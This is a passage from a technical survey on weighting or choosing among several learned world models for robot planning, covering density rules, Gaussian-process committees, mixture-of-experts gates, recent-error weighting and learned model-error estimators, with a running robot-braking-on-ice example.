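The rule did about as well as a network trained on all the images at once, without retraining anything. On a single domain it stayed close to that domain's own model, scoring 75.2% against 75.7% on the Amazon photographs, with an error of 1.45 against 1.46 on kitchen reviews. These are good results for recognising which model to use. But every test image and review came from a domain on which one of the models had trained, as with the ice, so the results don't show how the rule would handle a case like the ramp, which none of the models had trained on.

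A similar approach works for generative models. In *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026), a gate that combined two experts beat larger single models on most test mixtures, even when the experts' domains overlapped.

### Why density is hard to estimate

Hoffman and colleagues argue that rough density estimates are good enough because they are used only to compare the models' relevance. They estimated the review densities with simple language models and the image densities by applying kernel density estimation to features from the trained networks.

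Kernel estimates did less well on the reviews. *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) reports that they gave an error of 1.65 on the same four categories, the same as equal weights. Even in a one-dimensional artificial example with 1,000 samples, the estimates ranked the two densities in the wrong order around zero, because a single kernel width could not fit both the broad and the narrow clusters.

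Their remedy is to train a classifier to predict which log an input came from. If the logs are equally large, the correct output is Q(k | x) = D_k(x) / Σ_j D_j(x), so replacing D_k(x) with Q(k | x) leaves the rule unchanged. The classifier only has to learn how the logs differ, which is usually easier than learning the full distribution of each. On the reviews, the error fell to 1.59. Accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.5% on a census task, which was to predict whether people without a doctorate earned more than $50,000. Accuracy on the digits rose from 93.6% to 94.3%, but the classifier version also had 1,000 labelled images per set for fitting z instead of 200.

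The bound that Cortes and colleagues prove also grows with the fourth root of ε for kernel densities, but with p · ε for the classifier. For ε = 0.01, M = 1 and two models, these terms are 0.32 and 0.02, before further factors for estimation error.

A classifier outputs only the relative densities of the models' training data, so it can give one model 99% of the weight even at an input far from all of that data.

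In a high-dimensional state space, both versions can give the wrong model most of the weight, even with perfect estimates. Suppose engineers recorded the dry-floor log in a bright hall and the ice log in a dim one. The latent state contains 100 independent numbers that reflect the lighting, and the two logs differ by half a standard deviation in each. In the bright hall, these numbers together shift the odds toward the dry-floor log by 12.5 nats on average, or about 270,000 to 1. Now the robot drives onto ice in the bright hall. The surface reading shifts the odds toward model B by 99 to 1, but the combined odds are still about 2,700 to 1 for model A, and the robot hits the wall at 3.7 m/s. The weights are wrong even though the densities are correct, because most of the differences between the two logs have nothing to do with braking. A classifier would also use the lighting.

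### Gaussian-process committees

A Gaussian process is a regression method that interpolates between training points and gives every prediction a variance. The variance is small close to the data and rises farther away towards the prior variance v₀, which is the uncertainty before any data, so a separate density estimate is unnecessary. With a standard kernel and a single noise-free observation at distance d, the variance is v₀ · (1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²)), where the length scale ℓ determines how far one observation's influence reaches.

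A committee of Gaussian processes splits the data among several experts, originally to save computation, and combines their weighted predictions. The simplest version weights each expert by its precision, 1/v_k(x), where v_k(x) is the expert's predictive variance. Suppose the prior standard deviation of the stopping distance is 4 m. On ice, expert B's standard deviation is 0.5 m and expert A's equals the prior's 4 m. Their precisions are 4 and 0.0625, so A gets 1.5% of the weight.

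This version still counts experts that have no information. Where both have returned to the prior, their precisions add up and the committee's standard deviation drops to 2.8 m, although neither expert has relevant data. The robust Bayesian committee machine, which Marc Deisenroth and Jun Wei Ng proposed in 2015, corrects this by multiplying each expert's precision by

β_k(x) = ½ · [ln v₀ − ln v_k(x)],

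which falls to zero as the expert's variance returns to the prior. The committee's total precision is Σ_k β_k/v_k + (1 − Σ_k β_k)/v₀. Far from all the data, only the prior is left, with its standard deviation of 4 m, so the planner at least receives a warning along with the prediction.

The weights depend heavily on the kernel. If the surface reading never changed in expert A's log, the data can't determine how quickly A's variance should rise when that reading changes. A long length scale for the reading would keep A's variance low on ice.

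### Closeness to data is not accuracy

For a given kernel, a Gaussian process computes its variance from the locations of the training inputs, not the outcomes. An expert that predicted badly at those inputs would therefore have the same variance as one that predicted well. Densities have the same limitation because they measure only how common an input was. The tiny networks in the simulated pushing test predicted moving objects poorly even on familiar data, where a density-based weight would have favored them. Conversely, a model trained on grey ice may be accurate on blue ice, even though its density there is nearly zero.

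Density also penalises breadth, because each D_k sums to 1 however large the log. Suppose a general model's log holds a million stops spread evenly over 50 surfaces, and a specialist's holds 200, nearly all on ice. On ice their densities are 0.02 and 0.99, so with equal constants the specialist gets 98% of the weight, although the general model's log contains about a hundred times as many icy stops. Fitting z can partly correct this, but it provides only one number per model.

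One way to weight experts is by how close a new problem is to those they have solved. *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (Ubukata, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 60 search policies rather than world models. Each policy guides a search for a controller that keeps aircraft from colliding. Ubukata, Wang and colleagues trained the policies on small problems, with two or three aircraft and one to three altitude levels, then recorded which problems each policy solved and in how many steps. They estimate how many steps a policy will need on a new problem by averaging over the problems it solved, with closer ones counting more. Policies get more weight if they are expected to need fewer steps or have less uncertainty in their first move. The weights then stay fixed for the whole search.

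On 225 problems with up to 15 aircraft and 15 levels, single policies succeeded mostly at settings close to those they were trained on. The mixtures consistently solved more problems than any single policy, and most of the gain came from the first two or three policies added. So weighting by local competence can help on problems larger than those used in training, at least when two known numbers describe every problem.

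The cost estimate has a flaw, though, because it includes only solved problems, so a policy's failures don't count against it. A policy that had solved only one small problem, in 50 steps, would get an expected cost of 50 on a much larger one, unless the two problems were so far apart that the kernel weight was nearly zero. A policy that had solved a neighbour of the large problem in 5,000 steps would get an expected cost of about 5,000, and therefore less weight.

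Bayesian hierarchical stacking uses good and bad outcomes alike. Yao and colleagues write the local weights as

w_k(x) = exp(a_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(a_j(x)), with a_k(x) = μ_k + Σ_m α_mk · f_m(x),

where the f_m are chosen features of the input, such as the surface or the speed. They fit the weights to maximise Σ_i ln Σ_k w_k(x_i) · p_k(y_i), where p_k(y_i) is the probability that model k gives to outcome i without having trained on it. A prior pulls the coefficients α_mk towards zero, and the data determine how strongly. With an extremely strong pull, the weights are the same everywhere, as in ordinary stacking. With none, every region gets its own weights, and small regions overfit.

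For continuous inputs, Yao and colleagues recommend features that measure how far an input lies above or below the median, as a crude stand-in for the amount of training data nearby. The fit determines how much these features affect each model's weight.

One test of hierarchical stacking used a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh and five models that predicted whether a household would switch to a neighbour's well to avoid arsenic. Over 50 random splits, hierarchical stacking had the best average score and the best score on the worst-predicted households. The version without the pull towards shared weights set nearly all weights close to 0 or 1 and made the most overconfident forecasts of the four methods compared. In forecasts of state polls for the 2016 US election, local weights did better than fixed ones where there were many polls and about as well where there were few.

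In one example, Yao and colleagues combined two approximate fits of a Gaussian process, trained on inputs from a standard normal distribution, then tested the combination on inputs spread evenly between −3 and 3. The combination predicted better than an exact fit of the full model in the tails, where training data were scarce. This is encouraging, but it is a single one-dimensional example.

The weights are chosen to give good predictions for each input separately, so they need no adjustment when familiar inputs become more or less common. A robot that starts to meet ice nine times out of ten can keep the weights it learned when ice was rare. This holds only if the record already has some data near the new inputs and outcomes still depend on inputs in the same way. On a surface missing from the record, the weights revert towards those learned on other surfaces, so after a record of only dry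 stops, model A keeps most of the weight on ice. To prevent this, engineers would have to score both models on icy stops too, whereas the density rule needs only the inputs from each model's log.

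## Learned gates that choose among specialised models

Hierarchical stacking fits local weights to outcomes but keeps the models fixed, whereas a mixture of experts trains the weights and the models together. Its gate is a learned function that maps the current state or recent history to a weight for each model. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) set out the design that later systems build on.

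Every expert is a network that receives the same input x and makes its own prediction o_i(x). The gate is another network, which computes a score s_i(x) for each expert. The softmax function, the same formula that hierarchical stacking uses, turns the scores into weights:

p_i(x) = exp(s_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(s_j(x)).

Jacobs and colleagues argue against the obvious training objective, the squared error of the weighted average prediction, because each expert then learns to cancel the errors of the others. On ice, two equally weighted experts that predict stopping distances of 0 m and 16.3 m would have no loss, because their average is the correct 8.15 m, but neither expert would be useful to a planner on its own.

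Their loss treats the gate's weights as probabilities instead. It assumes that one expert, picked at random with probability p_i(x), produced the outcome y, with Gaussian noise around its prediction. The loss is the log loss of this mixture, leaving out a constant:

E = −ln Σ_i p_i(x) · exp(−½ ‖y − o_i(x)‖²).

An expert now lowers the loss only if its own prediction is close to the outcome. Training moves each expert towards the outcome in proportion to its responsibility,

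h_i = p_i(x) · exp(−½ ‖y − o_i(x)‖²) / Σ_j p_j(x) · exp(−½ ‖y − o_j(x)‖²),

which by Bayes' rule is the probability that expert i produced y. The derivative of E with respect to the gate's score s_i is p_i − h_i, so training also moves the gate's weights towards the responsibilities.

Small initial differences between the experts then grow. Suppose that early in training the weights are equal and the noise standard deviation is 1 m. One expert predicts a stop in 4 m on every surface, and the other predicts 5 m. On ice the robot stops in 8.15 m. The 5 m expert is closer, so it gets 97% of the responsibility and its prediction moves towards 8.15 m, while the other expert hardly changes. On the dry floor the robot stops in 1.02 m, so the 4 m expert gets 97%. After enough stops on both surfaces, one expert has become a dry-floor model and the other an ice model, and the gate has learned which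 sensor readings go with which expert.

In the original experiment, specialisation sped up learning but did not improve accuracy. The task was to classify four vowels using two frequencies from recordings of 75 speakers. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts classified 90% of the test cases correctly, as did single networks with about the same number of parameters. The mixtures took about 1,100 passes through the training data, while the single networks took at least 2,200. In every run, only two or three experts ended up with any weight.

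Because a gate learns from outcomes, it can learn to ignore the lighting that skewed the density weights in the bright hall, but only if the training record includes some icy stops in bright light. If every icy stop happened in the dim hall, the lighting predicts the better expert as well as the surface reading does, and training does not favour either cue.

### Sparse layers with the same name

The "mixture-of-experts" layers in many large language models work differently. Their experts are subnetworks inside one large network, and at each such layer a router selects a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This saves computation because, as *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports, only about 2–15% of the parameters are active for any one input. The experts output intermediate numbers for the next layer, not predictions about the world, so they have no prediction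 error of their own and the idea of a region of competence doesn't apply to them directly.

Experts also tend not to specialise in one subject. For each expert in one layer of the language model gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues found the 20 internal features that best predicted when the router would select it, then grouped them by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 in one group. On average, the features fell into 11.3 groups, compared with about 16.6 for a random assignment, so there was only some coherence. One likely reason is that training usually penalises uneven use of the experts, which pushes the router to spread tokens on the same subject over many of them.

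Researchers still disagree about what these experts do. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes them as performing narrow operations, such as handling conjunctions or legal citations, while *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that they have some preference for particular domains but also share a lot across domains. So better planning scores from a world model with such layers are not evidence that a gate has learned where each of several models is reliable.

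### Weights from recent prediction errors

A gate on the current state can't detect the hidden weight in the box-pushing experiment. Doya, Samejima and colleagues (2002), in *Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, weight each model by how well it has just predicted. After each step, model i gets the weight

λ_i(t) = λ_i(t−1)^α · exp(−e_i(t)² / 2σ²) / Z(t).

Here e_i(t) is the distance between the model's prediction and what happened, σ sets how large an error has to be to matter, and Z(t) makes the weights sum to 1. The constant α, between 0 and 1, discounts old evidence, so an error from k steps ago counts only α^k as much as a new one. With α = 1, the rule would become Bayesian model averaging.

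Suppose σ is 0.2 m/s and the robot starts with equal weights. One tenth of a second of braking on ice gives model A an error of 0.687 m/s, which lowers its log-likelihood by 5.9 nats and cuts its weight from 50% to 0.3%. If the robot has instead been braking on a long dry floor and then slides onto ice, model A starts with the higher weight. With α = 0.8, its log-weight advantage can't exceed about 30 nats, and model B has the higher weight after four steps, or 0.4 seconds. Bayesian averaging would need as many steps on ice as the robot had already spent braking on the dry floor. A smaller α switches faster but makes the weights more sensitive to noise.

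Doya and colleagues tested the rule on a hunter that chases prey across a 7×7 grid. Each prey keeps moving in one of four diagonal directions, but the state contains only its position relative to the hunter. The hunter used four modules, each with a world model and a controller, and each module specialised in one direction. It caught its prey in close to the minimum possible number of steps. Q-learning, a standard method that learns the values of actions without a world model, did worse. A gate that used only the current state could not have matched the modules, however well it was trained, because the position does not reveal the direction. But a single model that received the last two positions might have done as well, so the result is stronger evidence for using history than for using several models.

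Their other test was swinging up a pendulum whose mass and length changed between trials. When the second, longer pendulum appeared, performance on the original suffered too, because all the modules kept adjusting to whichever pendulum came last. The world models then gradually specialised in different pendulums, and the controller learned to swing up both. They did not test a third pendulum.

Recent errors help the gate choose between models only after an action whose outcome depends on the regime. While the robot coasts, both braking models predict the same speed, so their errors provide no new evidence about the surface. After two seconds of coasting, a 30-nat lead has shrunk to 0.3 nats and the weights are almost equal again. The first hard braking may then reveal the surface too late, whereas a brief tap on the brakes earlier would have revealed it safely.

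These weights also describe the present, but a planner needs weights for future states. Doya and colleagues' controller compares all candidate actions using the same current weights. If a rollout crosses from the dry floor onto ice, model A still gets more weight on the ice. A gate on the state could switch models partway through if the predicted state shows the ice. It is therefore better to weight models by recent error when the regime is hidden and lasts for a while, and to use a state gate when the regime is visible and changes within the planning horizon.

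In *MOSAIC Model for Sensorimotor Learning and Control*, Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato (2001) use a gate that assigns each model a weight based on visual cues. They multiply this weight by the likelihood of the model's latest prediction error, then rescale the products to sum to 1. They trained a simulated arm to move three objects, each with its own shape, and then gave the heaviest object the shape of the lightest. Before the movement, the gate favoured the light-object module. Soon after the arm began to move, the prediction errors shifted the weighting to the heavy-object module.

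Haruno and colleagues also tested objects that no module had trained on. The four modules had learned objects with different mass, damping and stiffness, and the new objects had values in between. In the case they describe in detail, the weights settled close to the blend that exactly reproduces the new object, and the arm's errors were about as small as with familiar objects. They expect worse performance for objects outside that range.

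A surface with a friction coefficient of 0.45, halfway between ice and the dry floor, works the same way. Both models are equally wrong, so they get equal weights, and the blended one-step prediction is a speed loss of 0.44 m/s per tenth of a second, which is correct. A rollout of these blended steps ends after 1.81 m, the true stopping distance, while averaging the two models' stopping distances gives 4.59 m. Blending therefore works better one step at a time. It is also sensitive to σ: on a surface a quarter of the way from ice to the dry floor, model A should get 25% of the weight, but with σ = 0.2 m/s it gets 5%. The icy ramp lies outside the range.

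### Three motion experts with labelled regimes

*MoRE* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent test of separate experts in a robot's world model. Its model represents an object and the robot's tool as clouds of points and predicts where the object's points will move. It has three experts, for pushing rigid objects, pushing deformable objects and grasping deformable objects. The rigid expert predicts one rotation and one shift for the whole object, so the object keeps its shape. The deformable experts predict a separate movement for every point.

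The gate is hard, meaning it gives one expert all the weight. It chooses again at every step of a rollout, using the current state and the last eight steps of motion. Zhu and colleagues trained it as a classifier on examples labelled with the correct regime, from about 20,000 simulated episodes and 7,000 real ones.

They then compared the full model with versions that lacked one part or another. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the predicted point positions.

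| Version | Pushing rigid objects | Pushing deformable objects | Grasping deformable objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert for everything | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| Soft weights, learned without regime labels | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| Experts inside the transformer, with one output format | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| Full model, but not trained on its own rollouts | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.047 |
| Full model | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
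| Separate expert that is told the regime | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.029 |

The full model's error was 27%, 14% and 30% lower than the single expert's in the three regimes. Added capacity can't explain much of this, because all the versions except the separate experts had about the same capacity and the same training data. The gain seems to come from specialisation, helped by output formats that suit each regime and by labels for which expert the gate should use. Without the labels, the soft gate did worse than a single expert at pushing deformable objects. Any soft mixture of a rigid and a flexible prediction also shows a rigid object deforming slightly.

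Training the model to recover from its own errors mattered at least as much as splitting it into experts. When Zhu and colleagues trained the full architecture only on real previous states instead of its own predictions, it did worse than the single expert in all three regimes.

The gate chose the right expert in 96.7% of cases overall (95.4% for rigid pushing, 94.9% for deformable pushing and 99.8% for grasping). Local weighting therefore works well inside these regimes, but it needs a history of the object's motion. The robot creates this history with a few random pushes at the start, which is fine for a toy on a table but not for a vehicle near a wall. Choosing again at every rollout step may also help less than it seems to, because after eight predicted steps the gate's history consists entirely of the model's own output. If the gate wrongly picks the rigid expert for a cloth, the predicted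 cloth moves rigidly, which probably makes the same choice more likely at the next step.

The evidence on planning is much weaker. A planner using MoRE succeeded in five of ten simulated trials, while one using DINO-WM, a world model that predicts image features, succeeded in two. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the two models differ in much more than their use of experts. On a real robot, which had to push a box and move a toy sloth into a target pose, MoRE ended closer to the goal than a single transformer without experts. Zhu and colleagues present those results as curves, without success counts.

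MoRE's lower prediction errors don't show that agents using it succeed more often. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compares several types of world model on a simulated navigation task. An ensemble had a ten-step prediction error of about 0.90, compared with 1.18 for a residual model, yet the agent collided in 38% of episodes when using the ensemble and 18% when using the residual model.

The objects in the MoRE tests varied widely, but every interaction belonged to one of the three regimes that the experts had trained on. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the model doesn't explicitly represent mass or friction, so it may confuse an empty bottle with one full of water.

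### Experts that are not complete models

*Prismatic World Model* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a soft gate on the latent state and action, with no regime labels. Four experts each output a direction in which the latent state could change, and the predicted change is the sum of these directions, weighted by the gate. To stop the experts from duplicating one another, the model removes from each expert's output any part that points in the same direction as the earlier experts' outputs, then scales what is left to length 1.

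Each expert therefore supplies a component of the prediction, and none can predict the next state alone. Li and colleagues note that the experts do not correspond one to one to physical events such as a foot touching the ground. A weight of 0.7 on an expert means the predicted change contains a lot of that component, and does not measure the expert's reliability.

This model replaced the single-network model in TD-MPC2, a system that plans in latent space. Over 30 simulated control tasks, the mean normalised score rose from 0.430 to 0.531, with improvements on 26 tasks. The mixture had more parameters than the single network, so its extra capacity could have caused the improvement. Other tests suggest that structure mattered more than capacity. Changing the number of experts between two and six made little difference to long predictions, and a version with 5 million parameters estimated rewards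 better than an ordinary mixture with 9 million.

The transfer test by Li and colleagues comes closer to an unfamiliar situation than anything in the MoRE paper. They trained a humanoid in one simulator, then ran it without further training in another, where contacts with the ground are much stiffer. The success rate was 12% with a single network, 24% with an ordinary mixture of experts and 88% with the Prismatic World Model. The ordinary mixture also had a gate, so most of the improvement came from the step that keeps the experts' outputs distinct. Li and colleagues suggest that the gate can adapt to new friction by reweighting the relevant experts, but the success rates alone are not enough to confirm this. The new contact physics lay outside the training data, but the body and the four tasks stayed the same, and the model was not tested on a real robot.

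Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, built ScaleZero, a planning agent that uses the sparse kind of expert layer. It has one world model for many tasks and plans by tree search, extending the most promising action sequences first. The table gives mean and median scores on 26 Atari games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
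|---|---|---|
| 26 agents, each trained on one game | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| One agent with ordinary layers | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| ScaleZero, one agent with expert layers | 0.39 | 0.16 |

ScaleZero's median score was no higher than the ordinary shared agent's, so its higher mean depends on large gains in some of the games. On 18 simulated control tasks, ScaleZero averaged 770 points, compared with 787 for separately trained agents. It matched the separate agents on three of four text adventures and scored 280 to their 295 on the fourth.

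Pu and colleagues attribute the gain to less interference during training. In a shared network, an update that improves play in one game can undo progress in another. When games use different experts, fewer of their updates change the same parameters. In trials on eight games, the expert layers gave the largest and most consistent improvement. Giving the network information about which game it was playing brought little lasting benefit, which suggests that recognising the game was not the main difficulty.

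This is specialisation only in a loose sense, and sparse layers also add capacity. The comparison in the table can't separate these two effects from each other or from the effect of ScaleZero's different image encoder. The comparison also provides no evidence for weighting complete models by their local reliability, and every evaluation used the tasks the agent had trained on.

### Why gates can be most confident far from their data

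A softmax gate can become more confident the farther an input lies from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for classifiers in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, and a gate has the same form, with models in place of classes.

The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each. An input that keeps moving in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate with distance, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing. Softmax depends on the exponential of that gap, so the top weight approaches 1. This happens in almost every direction, under the weak condition that no two scores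 have exactly the same slopes.

Suppose the robot's sensor measures how shiny the floor is, reading 0 on the dry floor and 1 on ice, and the gate has learned to score model B higher than model A by 10 · (r − ½) at reading r. On ice the gap is 5, so B gets 99.3% of the weight. On an oiled steel plate with a reading of 2, the gap is 15 and B gets 99.99997%, although the gate's training data included no such surface.

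Recent prediction errors may not correct this. In the basic version of MOSAIC, every step combines the gate's weights with the likelihood of only the latest error. If model A were right on the plate, one step of braking would count 5.9 nats against B, but the gate would still favour B by about 9,000 to 1. The same would happen at every step until the gate had learned from the new surface.

Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make classifiers less confident, only makes the overconfidence appear further from the training data. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network avoids this problem. It computes its scores from functions that peak at the training points and fade with distance. Far from all the training points, the scores approach zero and the weights become equal, much as they do with the smoothing term in the density rule. Hein and colleagues also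 trained ordinary networks to give unconfident answers on noise images, which greatly reduced confidence far from the data with hardly any loss of accuracy. An engineer could similarly train a gate towards equal weights on random inputs.

The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values can't, but the latent states in a long rollout often can.

Measurements on real gates show a milder version of the problem. Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, combined a network trained on city streets with one trained on highways, using a gate trained on both kinds of image. On ambiguous road scenes of a kind missing from the training data, the entropy of the gate's weights, which is high when the weights are nearly equal, was almost the same as on familiar images. The spread of the mixture's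 final predictions was more useful, and on the ambiguous scenes it was a better guide to errors than the spread from an equal average of the same two networks.

The router's scores may be a better guide to unfamiliar inputs than its weights. In tests on a language model, *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that the entropy of the router's choices was a weak sign of unfamiliar questions. The variance of the router's scores over several runs, each with random parts of the router switched off, was a better sign. It ranked an unfamiliar question above a familiar one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

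Giving the models equal weight far from the data would not help on the icy ramp. If the sensor measures only shininess, it reads 1 there, just as on level ice, so the gate again gives model B 99.3% of the weight.

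## Predicting each model's error before planning with it

A gate always gives weight to some model, even when every model is wrong. An alternative is to predict the size of each model's error separately and let the planner use a model only where its predicted error is small. On the icy ramp, good estimates of the two errors would rule out both braking models.

A model deviation estimator is a learned function that predicts how far a world model's prediction will be from the real outcome. LaGrassa and Kroemer (2021) introduced the idea in *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models*, for a robot arm that puts steel rods into containers. The arm's three skills are picking up a rod, lifting and dropping it, and opening a drawer. It also has three models that predict the result of a whole skill. A hand-written rod model assumes that a grasped rod stays rigidly attached to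 the gripper. A hand-written drawer model predicts how far the drawer slides but ignores the rods. A physics simulator covers all of this but is slow. None of these is a learned world model, but the method uses only their predictions, so it would work the same way with learned ones.

### Learning from executed plans

The arm first makes plans with all the models and executes them, recording each step's state s, action a and real next state s′. Each model then predicts the outcome of every recorded action, whichever model the plan came from. The distance between model i's prediction M_i(s, a) and s′ is the training label for model i's error estimator, so one real transition provides a label for every model. For each combination of skill and model, LaGrassa and Kroemer trained a small neural network as the estimator, which predicts the label from the state and action. They needed only 26 runs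 of one task and 17 of the other, which they expanded by swapping the two rods in the data and adding noise to the inputs.

The loss punishes underestimates more than overestimates. If d is the real error and d̂ the predicted one, it is

L = 3 · max(0, d − d̂)² + max(0, d̂ − d)².

Suppose that with a certain grasp, half the time the rod lands where the model predicted and half the time it lands 8 cm away, and the estimator's inputs don't distinguish the two cases. Under ordinary squared loss, the best estimate of the error is the average, 4 cm. Under the asymmetric loss it is 6 cm, so a planner with a 5 cm limit would reject the grasp. The asymmetry makes sense because an overestimate only makes the planner too cautious, while an underestimate can leave a rod where the arm can't pick it up again.

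A model's precondition is the set of state-action pairs whose predicted error is below a limit:

pre(M_i) = {(s, a) : d̂_i(s, a) < d_max}.

A model's estimated region of competence is where its predicted error stays within a chosen limit. Because the estimator outputs this error as a distance instead of a yes or no, engineers can change the limit for a new task without retraining. LaGrassa and Kroemer allowed an error of 8 cm for drops into an open box but only 5 cm for drops into a drawer.

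The choice of distance matters too. LaGrassa and Kroemer point out that if a model gets the contact between two objects wrong, the later motion can be very different even when the predicted and real states are close. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) gives an example in which a model was noisy only in the part of the state that determined which goal the agent should head for. The agent succeeded in 197 of 240 episodes, walked into a hazard in 35 and ran out of time in 8. Total prediction error gave no sign of which episodes would fail, so an estimator trained on it would not identify them either.

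### A planner that can reject every model

The planner searches through sequences of skills, starting from the current state. For each candidate action, it uses the fastest model whose precondition holds and adds the predicted next state to the search. If no precondition holds, it adds no state, so no plan can take that action from that state. A refined version keeps a separate queue of states for each fast model and calls the slow simulator only when those queues are empty or lead only to inefficient plans.

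In the braking example, suppose the limit is an error of 0.05 m/s per tenth of a second. On ice, only model B's error is below the limit, so the planner uses B. On the ramp, both models' errors exceed it. If the estimators predict this correctly, the planner can't use either model there and has to look for a route that avoids the ramp.

This is selection, because one model supplies the whole prediction for each step, though different steps of a plan can use different models. Its main advantage over averaging is that the planner can reject every model when all their predicted errors are too large. Averaging with error-based weights that sum to 1 would give model B most of the weight on the ramp because its predicted error is smaller than A's, even if both errors were too large. Selection also avoids averaging incompatible outcomes, such as a rod landing in the drawer and the same rod falling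 in front of it.

Averaging the models' predictions works better than selecting one model when the true outcome lies between the predictions. On the surface halfway between ice and dry floor, for example, both braking models have large errors, so a planner that selects would reject both, but their equal blend is correct. Averaging can also cancel small independent errors.

LaGrassa and Kroemer's rule picks the fastest acceptable model, which isn't always the most accurate. If the limit is 8 cm, it picks a fast model with a predicted error of 7 cm over a slow one with a predicted error of 1 cm. For learned models that run at similar speeds, choosing the one with the lowest predicted error would make more sense, while still rejecting them all if none is below the limit.

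LaGrassa and Kroemer prove that the cost of a plan is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest possible cost. With their settings, the multiple is 50 for the box task and 100 for the drawer task, so the guarantee is loose. It also assumes that the models agree wherever their preconditions overlap and that the preconditions are correct, which LaGrassa and Kroemer do not guarantee for learned preconditions.

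### Results with the steel rods

LaGrassa and Kroemer tested planning from ten start states per task on a real Franka arm. The table shows the average time to find a plan, leaving out searches that timed out.

| Planner | Rod in box | Rod in drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions, separate queues | 0.40 s | 3.69 s |
| Preconditions, one queue | 8.98 s | 5.27 s |
| A random model at each step | 40.00 s | 44.36 s |
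| Rod model only | 0.19 s | no plans |
| Simulator only | 31.23 s | 103.34 s |

Of the plans the arm executed, those from the two precondition planners and the simulator succeeded most often. Plans from the rod model alone or from random models often failed. The best-scoring plan often grasped the rod by its end, which works if the rod is rigidly attached to the gripper, as the rod model assumes, but the real rod pivots and usually falls. Planning with preconditions was about 80 times faster than with the simulator on the box task and 28 times faster on the drawer task. Reliability was comparable, though ten start states are too few to detect small differences in success.

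The drawer task shows most clearly why it helps to keep several models. The rod model can't be used to plan opening the drawer, nor the drawer model to plan moving the rod, but a plan can use each model for the step it covers. The simulator covers both steps, but it was less accurate than the rod model for picking up a rod, with an average error of 4.7 cm compared with 0.4 cm, partly because the simulated arm sometimes hit the drawer when the real one didn't. For drops, all three models had average errors above 8 cm, more than either task allowed, so the planner had to find drops that a model predicts well, such as those where the gripper holds the rod near its middle.

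Both tests used the same rods, containers and skills as the training data, so they show that the estimators can recognise each model's familiar failures, but not whether they can recognise new kinds.

### Is error easier to predict than motion?

The estimator is also a learned model, so it may be wrong in the states where the planner needs it. Suppose engineers train model B's estimator on stops from both surfaces, all on level ground. A tilt sensor reads 0 throughout, so the data don't determine how the estimate should change with slope. If training includes a penalty on large parameters, the tilt reading ends up with almost no effect, as with the ice sensor in the ensemble of dry-floor models. On the ramp, the estimator predicts the same tiny error as on level ice, so the planner uses model B and the robot hits the wall at 4 m/s.

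The usual reply is that error is easier to learn than motion. From a few attempts to brake on slopes, the estimator only has to learn how steep a slope can be before B's error is too large, while a new world model would have to predict the right speed on every slope and surface. When the error is well above the limit, even an imprecise estimate can be good enough. When LaGrassa and Kroemer's robot arm dropped a rod, the estimate of the drawer model's error was off by 7.6 cm on average, but it was always high enough to rule the model out.

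In *Learning where to trust unreliable models in an unstructured world* (2021), Mitrano, McConachie and Berenson tested this approach on robots that move rope among obstacles. They built on *Learning When to Trust a Dynamics Model* (2020), in which a classifier that identified reliable predictions kept a planner from dragging a rope under a hook, where it would get caught.

They first trained a model of how rope moves in free space, then collected data with obstacles and trained a classifier to predict whether the model's predicted next state would be close enough to the real one. The error limit was 6.5 cm for dragging a rope with one gripper and 2.5 cm for moving it with two arms. The planner added a step only if the classifier accepted it. If the classifier rejected all 32 sampled actions, a second network picked the action most likely to bring the rope back to a state where the model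 works.

*Data-Efficient Robotic Manipulation of Deformable One-dimensional Objects with Unreliable Dynamics* (Mitrano, 2024) reports success rates in simulation from 50 dragging trials and 100 two-arm trials.

| Method | Dragging | Two arms |
|---|---|---|
| One model of all rope motion, including contact | 32% | 18% |
| Free-space model, used everywhere | 60% | 47% |
| Free-space model with classifier | 76% | 61% |
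| The same, with learned recovery actions | not needed | 84% |

The model of all rope motion trained on as much data as the free-space model and classifier combined. It did far worse than even the classifier without recovery actions, which supports the reply. However, it used a different network design, which may explain some of the gap.

The free-space model also fails for an unusually simple reason. For dragging, planning with a hand-written rule that rejected any step in which the predicted rope entered an obstacle succeeded in 78% of trials, about the same as planning with the classifier. In this task, the classifier had to learn something close to that rule. A large neural network's errors may not follow such a simple rule, in which case predicting them could be as hard as predicting the motion.

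These trials placed the obstacles in new random arrangements, so the classifier could handle new layouts of familiar kinds of objects. When the researchers moved the two-arm task to a different robot in a mock-up of a car engine bay, they reused the rope model unchanged but had to retrain the classifier on similar scenes. In this case, the classifier was harder to transfer than the model whose reliability it predicts. Mitrano, McConachie and Berenson criticise uncertainty estimates based on training data because those estimates don't account for unseen scenarios, but their own classifier has the same weakness.

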